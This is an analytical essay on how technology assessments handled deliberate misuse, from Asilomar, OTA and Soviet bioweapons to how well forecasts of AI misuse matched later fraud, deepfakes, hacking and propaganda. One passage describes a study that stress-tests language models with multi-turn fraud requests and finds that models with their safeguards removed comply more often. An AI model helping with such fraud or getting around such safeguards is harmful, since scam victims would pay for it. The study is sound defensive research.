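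Government knowledge had hardly improved ten years after OTA complained about the scarcity of data. According to *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), congressional staff asked agencies about the threat to the country's information networks, and none could present a national assessment. One agency sent ten people to brief them, then admitted that only one worked full time on the problem.

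## Whether misuse was part of the question: genetic engineering and biological weapons

OTA's lists of computer threats left out fraud on the public partly because congressional committees had asked about dangers to an organisation's own computers. Critics also disagree about whether past assessors missed misuse because it is hard to foresee or because nobody asked them about it.

Coverage, the share of later misuses that an assessment named, depends on both:

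coverage = share of later misuses within the study's scope × share of those that the study named

Suppose a request includes half of the misuses that later happen, and the staff name 80% of those. Coverage is then 40%. Naming every misuse the request includes would raise coverage only to 50%, while broadening the request to include all misuses would raise it to 80% if the staff did equally well on the rest.

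Genetic engineering is a good test because the scientists who developed it discussed its dangers at a 1975 conference, when the Soviet Union was already planning to use the same biology for weapons.

### What the scientists at Asilomar discussed

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. This was early work on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", but he feared an accident, in which a virus that researchers handled every day turned out to cause cancer in people.

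Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work until an international meeting could consider the risks. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975.

The fullest account is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it turned the conference's conclusions into guidelines. He writes that most of the discussion was technical. Working groups reported on different kinds of genetic material and how dangerous each might be if it escaped. Participants debated which experiments needed sealed laboratories, and the British biologist Sydney Brenner pressed them to develop strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening,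 a panel of lawyers frightened the scientists by describing how injured laboratory workers might sue.

The conference therefore discussed legal liability but not weapons. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) quotes Berg from an interview late in his life: "We didn't discuss biological warfare." The safeguards also depended on the experimenter's good intentions. A weakened strain protects the public from a careless scientist but not from someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

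The feared accidents had not happened by 1991, though Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge the conference by what people learned later. The precautions may have helped. But scientists had concluded by 1977 that the usual laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978.

### Why the organisers left weapons out

The best evidence is a letter from David Baltimore, an MIT microbiologist who was one of the conference's organisers. On May 22, less than three months after the conference, he told Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the potential for new agents of biological warfare was "inherent" in the technology (Baltimore 1975). He explained that the conference had not discussed it "because we were more concerned about the potential public health consequences" of current research. He asked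 whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and whether other countries would read it the same way.

The organisers had therefore seen the danger by May 1975 at the latest. Decades later, Jacobsen reports, Baltimore said they had believed "somewhat naively" that every country was keeping to the treaty. Matthew Cobb, a biologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, similarly writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that weapons stayed off the agenda because the treaty had apparently dealt with them.

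The convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. NTI (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the convention's definition as intentionally broad, focused on hostile intent so that it would cover future advances in biology. But Baltimore's letter does not fit easily with the explanation he gave later. He wrote in May that the organisers had become concerned about the treaty's reach "now that the Asilomar Conference is behind us". They would have had less reason to ask about this if they had been sure in February that the treaty settled the matter. The letter is better evidence than the recollection because Baltimore wrote it at the time.

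The conference's origins also narrowed its agenda. The meeting grew out of a 1973 letter in which scientists warned about hazards to laboratory workers and the public. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, defined the meeting's purpose as finding ways to deal with "potential biohazards". Berg chose the participants, mostly from people who did the research.

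The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering explanation. In an email quoted in *spineless again*, a blog post by Biosafety Now, an advocacy group to which she belongs, she argues that the conference was meant to support a decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Some participants did fear legislation. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that one group's recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". But organisers who wanted to keep weapons out of the discussion would probably not have written to the arms control agency so soon afterwards. They may have thought that weapons were someone else's responsibility.

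Lack of foresight is the weakest explanation. Lederberg had warned disarmament negotiators in Geneva in 1970 that governments could use the new biology for weapons, and he attended Asilomar. Other biologists took up the question afterwards, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits him with having earlier persuaded President Nixon to end military research on toxins. In March 1976, Meselson (1976) wrote to a staff member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the convention certainly prohibited military uses of recombinant DNA, but that an explicit official statement on the record would help.

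Lederberg was less sure. In *Soviet Interpretations of Recombinant DNA*, a memo responding to a 1977 article by two Soviet writers, he pointed to what he considered a loophole. The convention covers "biological agents" and toxins, and a government might claim that synthetic DNA was neither. These biologists, who helped develop the technology, raised the question of weapons several years before any official assessor is known to have done so. But they raised it with arms control specialists, and it did not become part of the debate about laboratory safety.

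### The Soviet programme

Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. In its last minutes, their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Fredrickson reported the remark in 1991 without suggesting anything was odd about it. According to Cobb, the "affable members of the Soviet delegation" were involved in a secret weapons programme that their country had recently begun.

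The programme worked behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev picked the name in 1973, a year after his country signed the convention. To outsiders, Biopreparat appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. Igor Domaradskij, the first scientific director of its site at Obolensk, near Moscow, recalled that the planners had made it look like a sanatorium from space, with supposed patients playing volleyball in the grounds. In 1980 the programme sent a young scientist, Sergei Popov, to the University of Cambridge for six months. His hosts did not know that he had come to learn techniques for weapons research.

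By 1989 Popov's team had genetically altered germs and tested them on animals. Much of Jacobsen's detail comes from Popov and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief. Their more dramatic claims deserve some caution because both were describing their own importance. But the programme's existence is not in doubt. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued work on biological weapons.

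The scientists at Asilomar debated accidents that mostly never happened, while the Soviet Union, which had sent delegates, was preparing to use genetic engineering for war. It never used the resulting weapons in a war, so by a strict standard this might count only as preparation for misuse. In 1979, however, anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility and killed 66 people, according to the Hoover Institution.

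### What OTA asked about genetics

In 1976, thirty members of the House of Representatives asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study recombinant DNA, and support from two committees later broadened the request. OTA's report, *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, appeared in 1981. Its foreword gives five examples of the issues it covers: federal support for research, better farm animals, the risks of genetic engineering, patents on living organisms, and the public's role in decisions. Its 13 chapters include one on risk and one on regulation but none on weapons, so weapons were at most a side issue.

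The advisory panel also had 13 members. Most were scientists, and the others included a lawyer, a biotechnology executive and a health and safety official from a trade union. None represented a defence or arms control body. Norton Zinder, a geneticist, had served on the committee that planned the Asilomar conference, and Harold Green, the lawyer, had spoken there on public policy. Their presence may help to explain why the risks OTA considered were so similar to those considered at Asilomar.

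A 1981 Christian Science Monitor article, *Promise and challenge of genetics*, gives the same impression. It described the main finding on risk by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as being that early fears of creating dangerous microbes and accidentally releasing them were largely ill-founded. OTA still wanted strict controls on work with organisms that cause disease. In the late 1980s, it began a new series on biotechnology. The volume on field tests of engineered organisms listed the subjects of the others as the ownership of human tissue, public opinion, investment and patents, with weapons again absent.

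OTA's staff could analyze deliberate attacks. Their 1990 study of the power grid covered sabotage because two committees had asked about it. The contrast with genetics is good evidence, though not proof, that the request mattered more than the staff's ability. The two projects had different people, and evidence of sabotage was easier to find. Saboteurs had already attacked hundreds of American energy facilities, but there was no publicly known attack with an engineered germ.

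### When terrorism and weapons came into scope

Congress began to ask OTA about terrorism after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Much of OTA's two-volume *Technology Against Terrorism*, published in 1991 and 1992, dealt with detecting explosives and protecting aircraft, which was reasonable after Lockerbie.

In 1993, 18 years after Baltimore's letter, OTA published two studies of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The first, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, estimated that an anthrax attack on Washington could kill between one and three million people in the worst conditions. The second, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, examined the use of genetic engineering in weapons, which the 1981 study had treated as marginal. OTA doubted that genetic engineering would produce germs much deadlier than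 those found in nature, but thought it might make some germs more useful to weapon makers.

Both studies were mainly about governments. On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The group had also tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

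| | OTA's emphasis in 1993 | Tokyo, 1995 | American letters, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Governments | A religious group | An Army scientist, according to the FBI |
| Weapon | Nuclear, chemical or biological | Chemical | Biological |
| Deaths | Millions in the worst case | 13 | 5 |
| Genetic engineering | Considered | None | None |

OTA was right that chemical and biological weapons were a growing concern, but its 1993 studies would have led readers to prepare for the wrong attackers. Part of the reason, again, is that Congress requested the studies out of concern about countries such as Iraq and North Korea. The worst-case estimate shouldn't count as a failed forecast, because OTA did not predict that such an attack would happen.

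But OTA might not have learned of Aum Shinrikyo even if the request had been wider. The group had secretly begun its biological work by 1990. Senate investigators found in 1995 that American intelligence and police agencies had given it almost no attention before the subway attack, although watching for terrorism was part of their job.

The anthrax letters would have been harder still to foresee. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at the Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. OTA's computer specialists had put dishonest insiders near the top of their list of threats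 in 1986, but its studies of proliferation concentrated on foreign governments.

### The National Academies make misuse the subject

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) started from the possibility that someone would deliberately misuse legitimate research. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before scientists did or published them. It wanted the local committees that already checked recombinant DNA experiments for safety to do much of the reviewing. Reviewers in the system that had grown out of Asilomar would then have considered misuse as well as accidents.

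The government created the advisory board the committee had recommended but was slow to require reviews. In late 2011 the board asked two teams that had already finished experiments on bird flu to leave some details out of their papers. A few months later it considered revised versions and changed its advice. Fink's proposal was meant to catch such problems before the work was done, and a review at the planning stage could have done so here. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review the research they funded for this kind of risk.

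That was 37 years after Asilomar. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might be a good model for governing AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. Because of this delay, anyone who follows that advice will need to decide whether to copy the rules of 1975 or those that came after 2004.

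The Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) came closer to the kind of ranking that officials need. The Department of Defense had asked for it. The committee compared possible misuses of synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, on four points:

1. how easy the technology is to use
2. how well the result would work as a weapon
3. what skills and organisation an attacker would need
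4. how far defenders could prevent or limit the harm

The committee was more concerned about new ways to produce known dangers than about creating entirely new germs. Its ranking was a much better basis for spending than an unranked list. But the committee judged what people could do, not what any particular group intended, so the ranking did not include the chance of an attack. The ranking also cannot yet be checked against events, because no known attack has used these methods.

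In 2018 one committee had to consider all four of the ranking's points for the same list of technologies. Earlier studies had addressed them separately. Asilomar covered the technology and safeguards against escape, while OTA's proliferation studies covered weapons and the governments that might want them.

The Academies' next study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), applied similar questions to AI tools for biological design. Its committee concluded that existing tools could help design simple biological molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because there was too little suitable data. It recommended watching for particular advances that would change this judgement. Six months later, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed working viruses that infect only bacteria. They had modelled these on a known virus, so the committee's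 conclusion may still hold if read narrowly, but the result justifies its advice to keep watching.

### Three separate traditions

One explanation for the long delay is that the people who assessed technology and those who worried about attacks belonged to different professions. Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel's *TA for human security* describes three "security cultures", each with its own idea of a threat and its own allies.

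Dual-use control deals with technologies that have both peaceful and hostile uses. It developed during the Cold War around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it works mainly through treaties and export rules. Cybersecurity grew out of cooperation between the American government and computer companies, which look for technical fixes to hacking and hostile software. Technology assessment, which Sinozic-Martinez and Jahnel trace to OTA, mainly concerns people's rights and welfare. It relies on public money and has less legal authority and commercial support than the other two.

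This division fits the history of genetic engineering well. Baltimore passed the question of weapons from a meeting about laboratory safety to an arms control agency. OTA split the subject in the same way, with its health and life sciences division writing the 1981 study and its international security staff writing about weapons in 1993. Each group could assume that the other was covering the rest of the subject.

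The typology has exceptions. OTA also studied computer crime and sabotage of the power grid, and some people, such as Lederberg, contributed to the science, the safety debate and arms control. The typology describes broad tendencies and does not establish that the divisions caused anyone to miss a danger. It is also a poor guide to exploitative uses, which assessors often noticed because they already cared about privacy and workers' rights.

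Gazos, Madeira and colleagues (2024) argue in *New and emerging perspectives for technology assessment* that deliberate misuse has "rarely been addressed" in their field. They say assessors concentrated on well-meaning scientists and investors who overlooked the consequences. This is too strong for the field as a whole, given OTA's work on the grid, but it fits the studies of genetics.

Gazos and colleagues also point out that, even with a wider request, assessors could not consult terrorists the way they now often consult other people with a stake in a technology. Records of past crimes are of limited help because they don't show what offenders will try next. In one project, Gazos and colleagues instead asked experts in two rounds which technologies extremists might use, then studied the most likely ones in more detail. They recommend continuous monitoring by many observers because a single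 study soon goes out of date.

### Secrecy or scope

Defenders of the early assessors answer more simply that the Soviet Union hid its programme. Security guards at Obolensk confiscated scientists' notes after secret briefings. According to Jacobsen, the first Western intelligence officer to learn of the plan was Christopher Davis of British defence intelligence, who questioned a defector in 1989. On this view, if spies needed 16 years to learn of it, a panel of geneticists in California or a small office in Washington could not have discovered it.

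This is a good defence for missing Biopreparat but a poor one for leaving out weapons, because Baltimore saw without any secret information that the technique might be useful to a weapons programme. The convention was public, and anyone who read it could see that it provided for no routine inspections. An assessor could have concluded in 1975 that a government might cheat, that its weapons laboratories would look much like medical ones, and that other countries would have trouble finding out. All of that turned out to be true of the Soviet programme.

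There was also public cause for suspicion. A year before OTA published its study in April 1981, the American government had openly questioned the Soviet Union about the anthrax outbreak. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some respected scientists, including Meselson, found that explanation plausible. In 1984 the journalist William Kucewicz argued in the *Wall Street Journal*, relying largely on accounts from Soviet émigrés, that Moscow was using genetic engineering to develop weapons. Many experts rightly thought his evidence was thin, but his main conclusion was correct.

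Secrecy concealed the scale and most of the dates and made the actor uncertain, so even an assessment that covered weapons could not have given a fully specific warning. The studies did not examine the means of misuse because their scope was narrow. An assessment that did so could have given Congress a reason to press for inspections or pay for better defences. Whether Congress would have done either is doubtful, since the Soviet Union resisted inspections and warnings about the power grid produced little action for 24 years.

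Public discussion of weapons could also have done harm. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his organisation had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. That is a strong reason for assessors to leave out technical detail and avoid exaggeration. It does less to justify the silence at Asilomar, because the Soviet government had already started its programme before the conference.

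In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. This time biological weapons were part of one of the five main themes, and participants later published statements that included a call to ban such weapons. The organisers had also drawn attention to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Cobb, who attended, wrote that participants hardly discussed it and that discussions "sometimes have their own logic".

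## Whether forecasts of AI misuse came true

In February 2017, 42 years after the scientists at Asilomar left weapons off their agenda, specialists met in Oxford for a workshop devoted to deliberate misuse, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 2018 report that followed and two forecasts from 2019 are now old enough to compare with what people have done with AI.

### The Oxford workshop

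Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford and Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge chaired the workshop. On the first day, experts on cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks that focused on neglected risks. Small groups then discussed possible attacks, followed by possible defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which defences looked useful and practical. The account of the workshop mentions no similar vote on the attacks, and the later report does not rank them.

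*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) combined notes from a workshop with further research. Its 26 authors included academics, security specialists and three employees of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, so AI enthusiasts contributed to what the report got right.

In "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), Brundage and colleagues mainly argued about labour, expecting AI to weaken the trade-off between quality and quantity in many kinds of attack. A criminal who sends phishing messages, for example, can write a few convincing ones or send many poor ones. Suppose 20 tailored messages a day, of which one in ten works, give two victims, while 10,000 identical messages, of which one in 10,000 works, give one. If software can tailor all 10,000 and one in 200 works, the criminal gets 50 victims a day. They added that attackers might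 no longer need to speak their victims' language.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* outlined 19 scenarios in three domains. The digital ones included automated hacking and phishing, the physical ones included drone attacks, and the political ones included surveillance and faked videos of national leaders. The paper illustrated some of them with short stories. In one, ransomware called WannaLaugh infects hundreds of millions of devices. In another, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips in with a Berlin ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister.

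*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its scenarios have a deadline of February 2023. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be possible by then. Scoring them is therefore a little unfair, as it was for Project 2020, but the deadline makes them easier to score than most warnings.

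### A ranking from University College London

In February 2019 University College London invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. Fourteen came from universities, ten from government, the police and defence, and seven from companies. They ranked the dangers, which the Oxford group had not done.

The participants worked in groups of four to six. Each group sorted crimes onto a grid of 16 spaces, with most of the spaces in the middle columns, so that only a few crimes could go at either end. The groups filled in separate grids for harm, for the criminal's profit, for how achievable the crime was, and for how hard it would be to stop. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged and standardised the results, and combined them:

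severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents the chance of success and the second represents the damage. A crime's score is the smaller of the two, so it has to do reasonably well on both to rank high. A crime with sums of 4 and −1 scores −1 and ranks below a crime with sums of 1 and 1.

Impersonation by faked audio or video ranked first. The other five crimes in the top group were the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Automated cyberattacks and attack drones were in the middle group. The workshop's forecasts covered up to 15 years, ending in 2034.

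The method tended to rank crimes with many victims higher. Participants put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because each case involves one person and they saw no way for it to operate at scale. The organisers acknowledged, however, that such crimes can be extremely damaging. Under the formula, a low harm score keeps a crime's ranking down, however easy the crime is to commit.

### GPT-2 and the misuse that OpenAI found

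In the same month, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses:

1. misleading news articles
2. impersonation of other people online
3. abusive or faked posts on social media
4. spam and phishing

Because of these worries, OpenAI at first released only a version 8% the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5, as Synced (2019) reported.

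The delay gave outside researchers time to run tests. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But by the time OpenAI released the full version, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

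This could mean that the slow release prevented misuse, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI had written in February that the model needed several tries to produce a good sample, and that even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. A propagandist could get better text by hiring a writer. All four uses appeared later with better models, so the warning was early but correct about what people would do.

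OpenAI was less accurate about which misuse would matter most. In June 2020 it began letting outside developers use GPT-3, a much stronger model, through an online service that it could monitor. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than the political propaganda the company had concentrated on. Its examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play that acted out racist fantasies. The 2019 list had included spam but not racist role-play.

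OpenAI ranked the risks of GPT-3 misuse in the wrong order, which led to a misplaced safeguard. Past propagandists had written long articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of text GPT-3 could produce. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that make misleading material look popular might be the greater risk.

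This review deserves more trust than Project 2020's because its authors reported an error by their own employer, OpenAI, and one of them, Brundage, had chaired the Oxford workshop. But OpenAI published no totals for each kind of misuse and could see only what people did on its own service. Skilled propagandists were also probably harder to detect than sellers of fake medicine.

### Cyberattacks

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of respondents from Black Hat, a large security conference, thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. When the report came out, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of attackers doing so, but they noted that investigators often can't tell whether a person or a program carried out an attack.

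AI systems took more than five years to develop the necessary hacking skill. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between programs that attacked each other, and the winner then did poorly against human experts. In a more recent DARPA contest, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

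In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that intruders had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an attack, with people making only the main decisions. This was close to the "more sophisticated automation of hacking" that the 2018 report had described, but it came almost three years after the report's deadline. As of February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI conducted from start to finish.

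Bengio and colleagues also compared trends in different kinds of attack. They judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, but thought it had made only a limited contribution to the theft of data and passwords. AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale and had not created new ones. This supports the 2018 report's expectation that existing threats would grow, but gives less support to its expectation of new kinds of attack.

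Even recent assessments can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave breaking encryption as an example of a task beyond current AI systems. On December 5 of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

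The closest real event to the WannaLaugh story was an alarm in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reported that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP through audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released patches on October 21, but word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before site owners could install the patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

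By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. Five days is too short to call the warning a false alarm. Site owners also took precautions because of the warning, so it may have helped prevent mass attacks. The PHP case fits the first half of the WannaLaugh story, in which large companies benefit from AI tools first and criminals adopt them "after a year or two".

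### Fraud and cloned voices

The 2018 report was most accurate about impersonation. Brundage and colleagues expected that criminals would use software to imitate voices, and that chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations and might eventually appear as someone else in a video call.

In March 2019, thirteen months after the report, fraudsters who apparently used a cloned voice persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues. The London workshop had ranked this kind of crime first, and its examples included criminals posing as people's children to get money from their elderly parents.

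The prediction about language also came true. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who befriended victims online and talked them into fake investments. One network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Other accounts posed as law firms, a dating agency and American officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

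An interest in golf is the kind of personal detail that attackers exploit in the 2018 report. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, criminals learn that a security manager likes model trains and send her an infected brochure for a model train sale.

AI seems to help fraudsters mainly by doing their work and much less by teaching them how to commit fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 language models responded to requests for help with romance scams, impersonating chief executives, and identity theft. Each test was a series of 12 requests that followed the stages of a real fraud, from choosing a victim to avoiding detection. The models refused or gave only generic material in 88.5% of the 20,088 evaluations, and gave something ready to use, or better, in 5.6%. Models altered to remove their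 safeguards gave something ready to use, or better, in 22.5% of their evaluations.

Mai and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't cover cloned voices or faked video. They also used fixed questions, whereas a patient criminal would adapt his to the model's answers. The results still count against the 2018 report's expectation that AI would give unskilled people abilities that had previously taken training. So far, AI has affected fraud more by making labour cheaper than by giving people new abilities.

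### Sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes

The worst error in ordering the threats concerned deepfakes. They appeared in late 2017, when people began putting other people's faces into pornographic videos, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing their report. The report gave deepfakes one paragraph near the end of its chapter on political security. It treated the realism of some videos as an early sign that the public would stop believing what it saw, and noted that websites had begun to remove them. It did not mention the harm to the women whose faces were used.

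By contrast, faked videos of state leaders, one of the report's 19 scenarios, did appear before the deadline. In March 2022 a video falsely showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, but it was crude and he denied it within hours. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Researchers still argue about whether a faked recording that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election affected the result, and no other national election offers an equally plausible case.

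Most deepfakes were sexual from the start. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed fake content that harms individuals first among malicious uses, and its first examples were pornography made without the subject's consent and sexual images of children. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after users had used it to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and some of children.

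The forecasters had evidence, since the videos already existed. But they were asking about the security of states and societies, so they treated a fake video of a woman mainly as evidence about trust. Participants in the London workshop made a related mistake in assuming that crimes against individuals could not become widespread. They can if the software is cheap and simple enough for many people to each use it against one victim, such as a classmate or a former partner. Staff at a domestic-violence shelter would probably have seen this sooner, because they already knew how often people use ordinary technology against someone close to them.

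### Propaganda and persuasion

Forecasters still expected AI to change propaganda even after OpenAI's 2022 review. A January 2023 report with two OpenAI policy researchers among its six authors concluded that language models "will likely transform online influence operations", according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023).

Propagandists did take up AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and the influence operations it described included a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister.

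There is much less evidence that these campaigns changed anyone's mind. One promoted the right-wing party Alternative for Germany and attacked NATO, but OpenAI said its overall reach was limited, The Decoder reported. OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe abuse of its products as ineffective, but the finding is plausible because AI makes posts easier to write without making people read them.

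Experiments show that AI can persuade people who pay attention. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In a November experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more covert method. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that this was its purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that the chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which it argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

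The 2018 report warned of groups that could "target precisely the right message at precisely the right time". It correctly predicted that AI would be persuasive, but the strongest effect in the November experiment came from open argument. That method is hard for propagandists to use because they must first get a stranger to sit through the conversation.

A shift of one point could still decide a close election if it affected most voters. To achieve that, someone would have to control a chatbot that most voters used for weeks. A company that owns a popular chatbot is much closer to that position than a team of foreign propagandists. Brundage and colleagues touched on this when they wrote that media platforms could sway opinion by promoting some content and burying the rest, but most of their political scenarios concern governments and outside manipulators.

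### Drones and driverless cars

The scenarios of physical attacks have the weakest record. The Islamic State was already dropping explosives from hobby drones before the report came out, and in August 2018 attackers flew drones carrying explosives towards President Nicolás Maduro at a parade in Caracas. People steered the drones in both cases. By February 2023 no terrorist group had carried out a publicly known attack with a swarm of autonomous drones, and no robot had assassinated a minister.

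The 2018 report was right that drones would matter as weapons, but it stressed their use by small groups and individuals, and the main users turned out to be governments. Drones transformed the war in Ukraine, where armies operated most of them and human pilots flew most of those. OTA's studies of chemical and biological weapons had similarly identified an important kind of weapon but concentrated on the wrong users.

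The London workshop placed driverless vehicles in its top group because terrorists had recently driven ordinary vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, Barcelona and other cities. No publicly known attack of this kind has used a driverless vehicle. The participants had noted that an attacker would have to override the car's safety systems, while anyone can rent a van. The forecast has eight years left to run, so it doesn't yet count as a false alarm, but a police force that followed the ranking would have spent money on this threat too early.

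### How the forecasts score

The table compares eight of the 2018 report's predictions with what happened, using the London workshop's ranking where it covered the same danger. The last two rows show harms that the forecasters mentioned only in passing or not at all.

| Misuse | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing | Rank in London | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices in fraud | Common | 2019, before the deadline | First | None |
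| Tailored phishing written by AI | Common | Mostly after the deadline | Top group | Date |
| Hacking done mostly by AI | At least one documented attack | 2025, after the deadline | Middle group | Date |
| Discovery of software flaws by AI | Common, but the best-documented cases are defensive | After the deadline | Middle group | Date |
| Fake videos of leaders | Frequent, with little proven effect | 2022, before the deadline | First, with voice cloning | Order |
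| Automated, personalised propaganda | Automated, with limited reach and little sign of personal tailoring | Mostly after the deadline | Top group | Order and date |
| Automated state surveillance | Widespread | Already happening in 2018 | Not ranked | None |
| Terrorist attacks with autonomous drones | None publicly known by the deadline | Missed the deadline | Middle group | Date, or a false alarm |
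| Sexual deepfakes | Very common | Already happening in 2018 | Not ranked | Order |
| Harm to minors from companion chatbots | Lawsuits over deaths | After the deadline | Not ranked | Kind |

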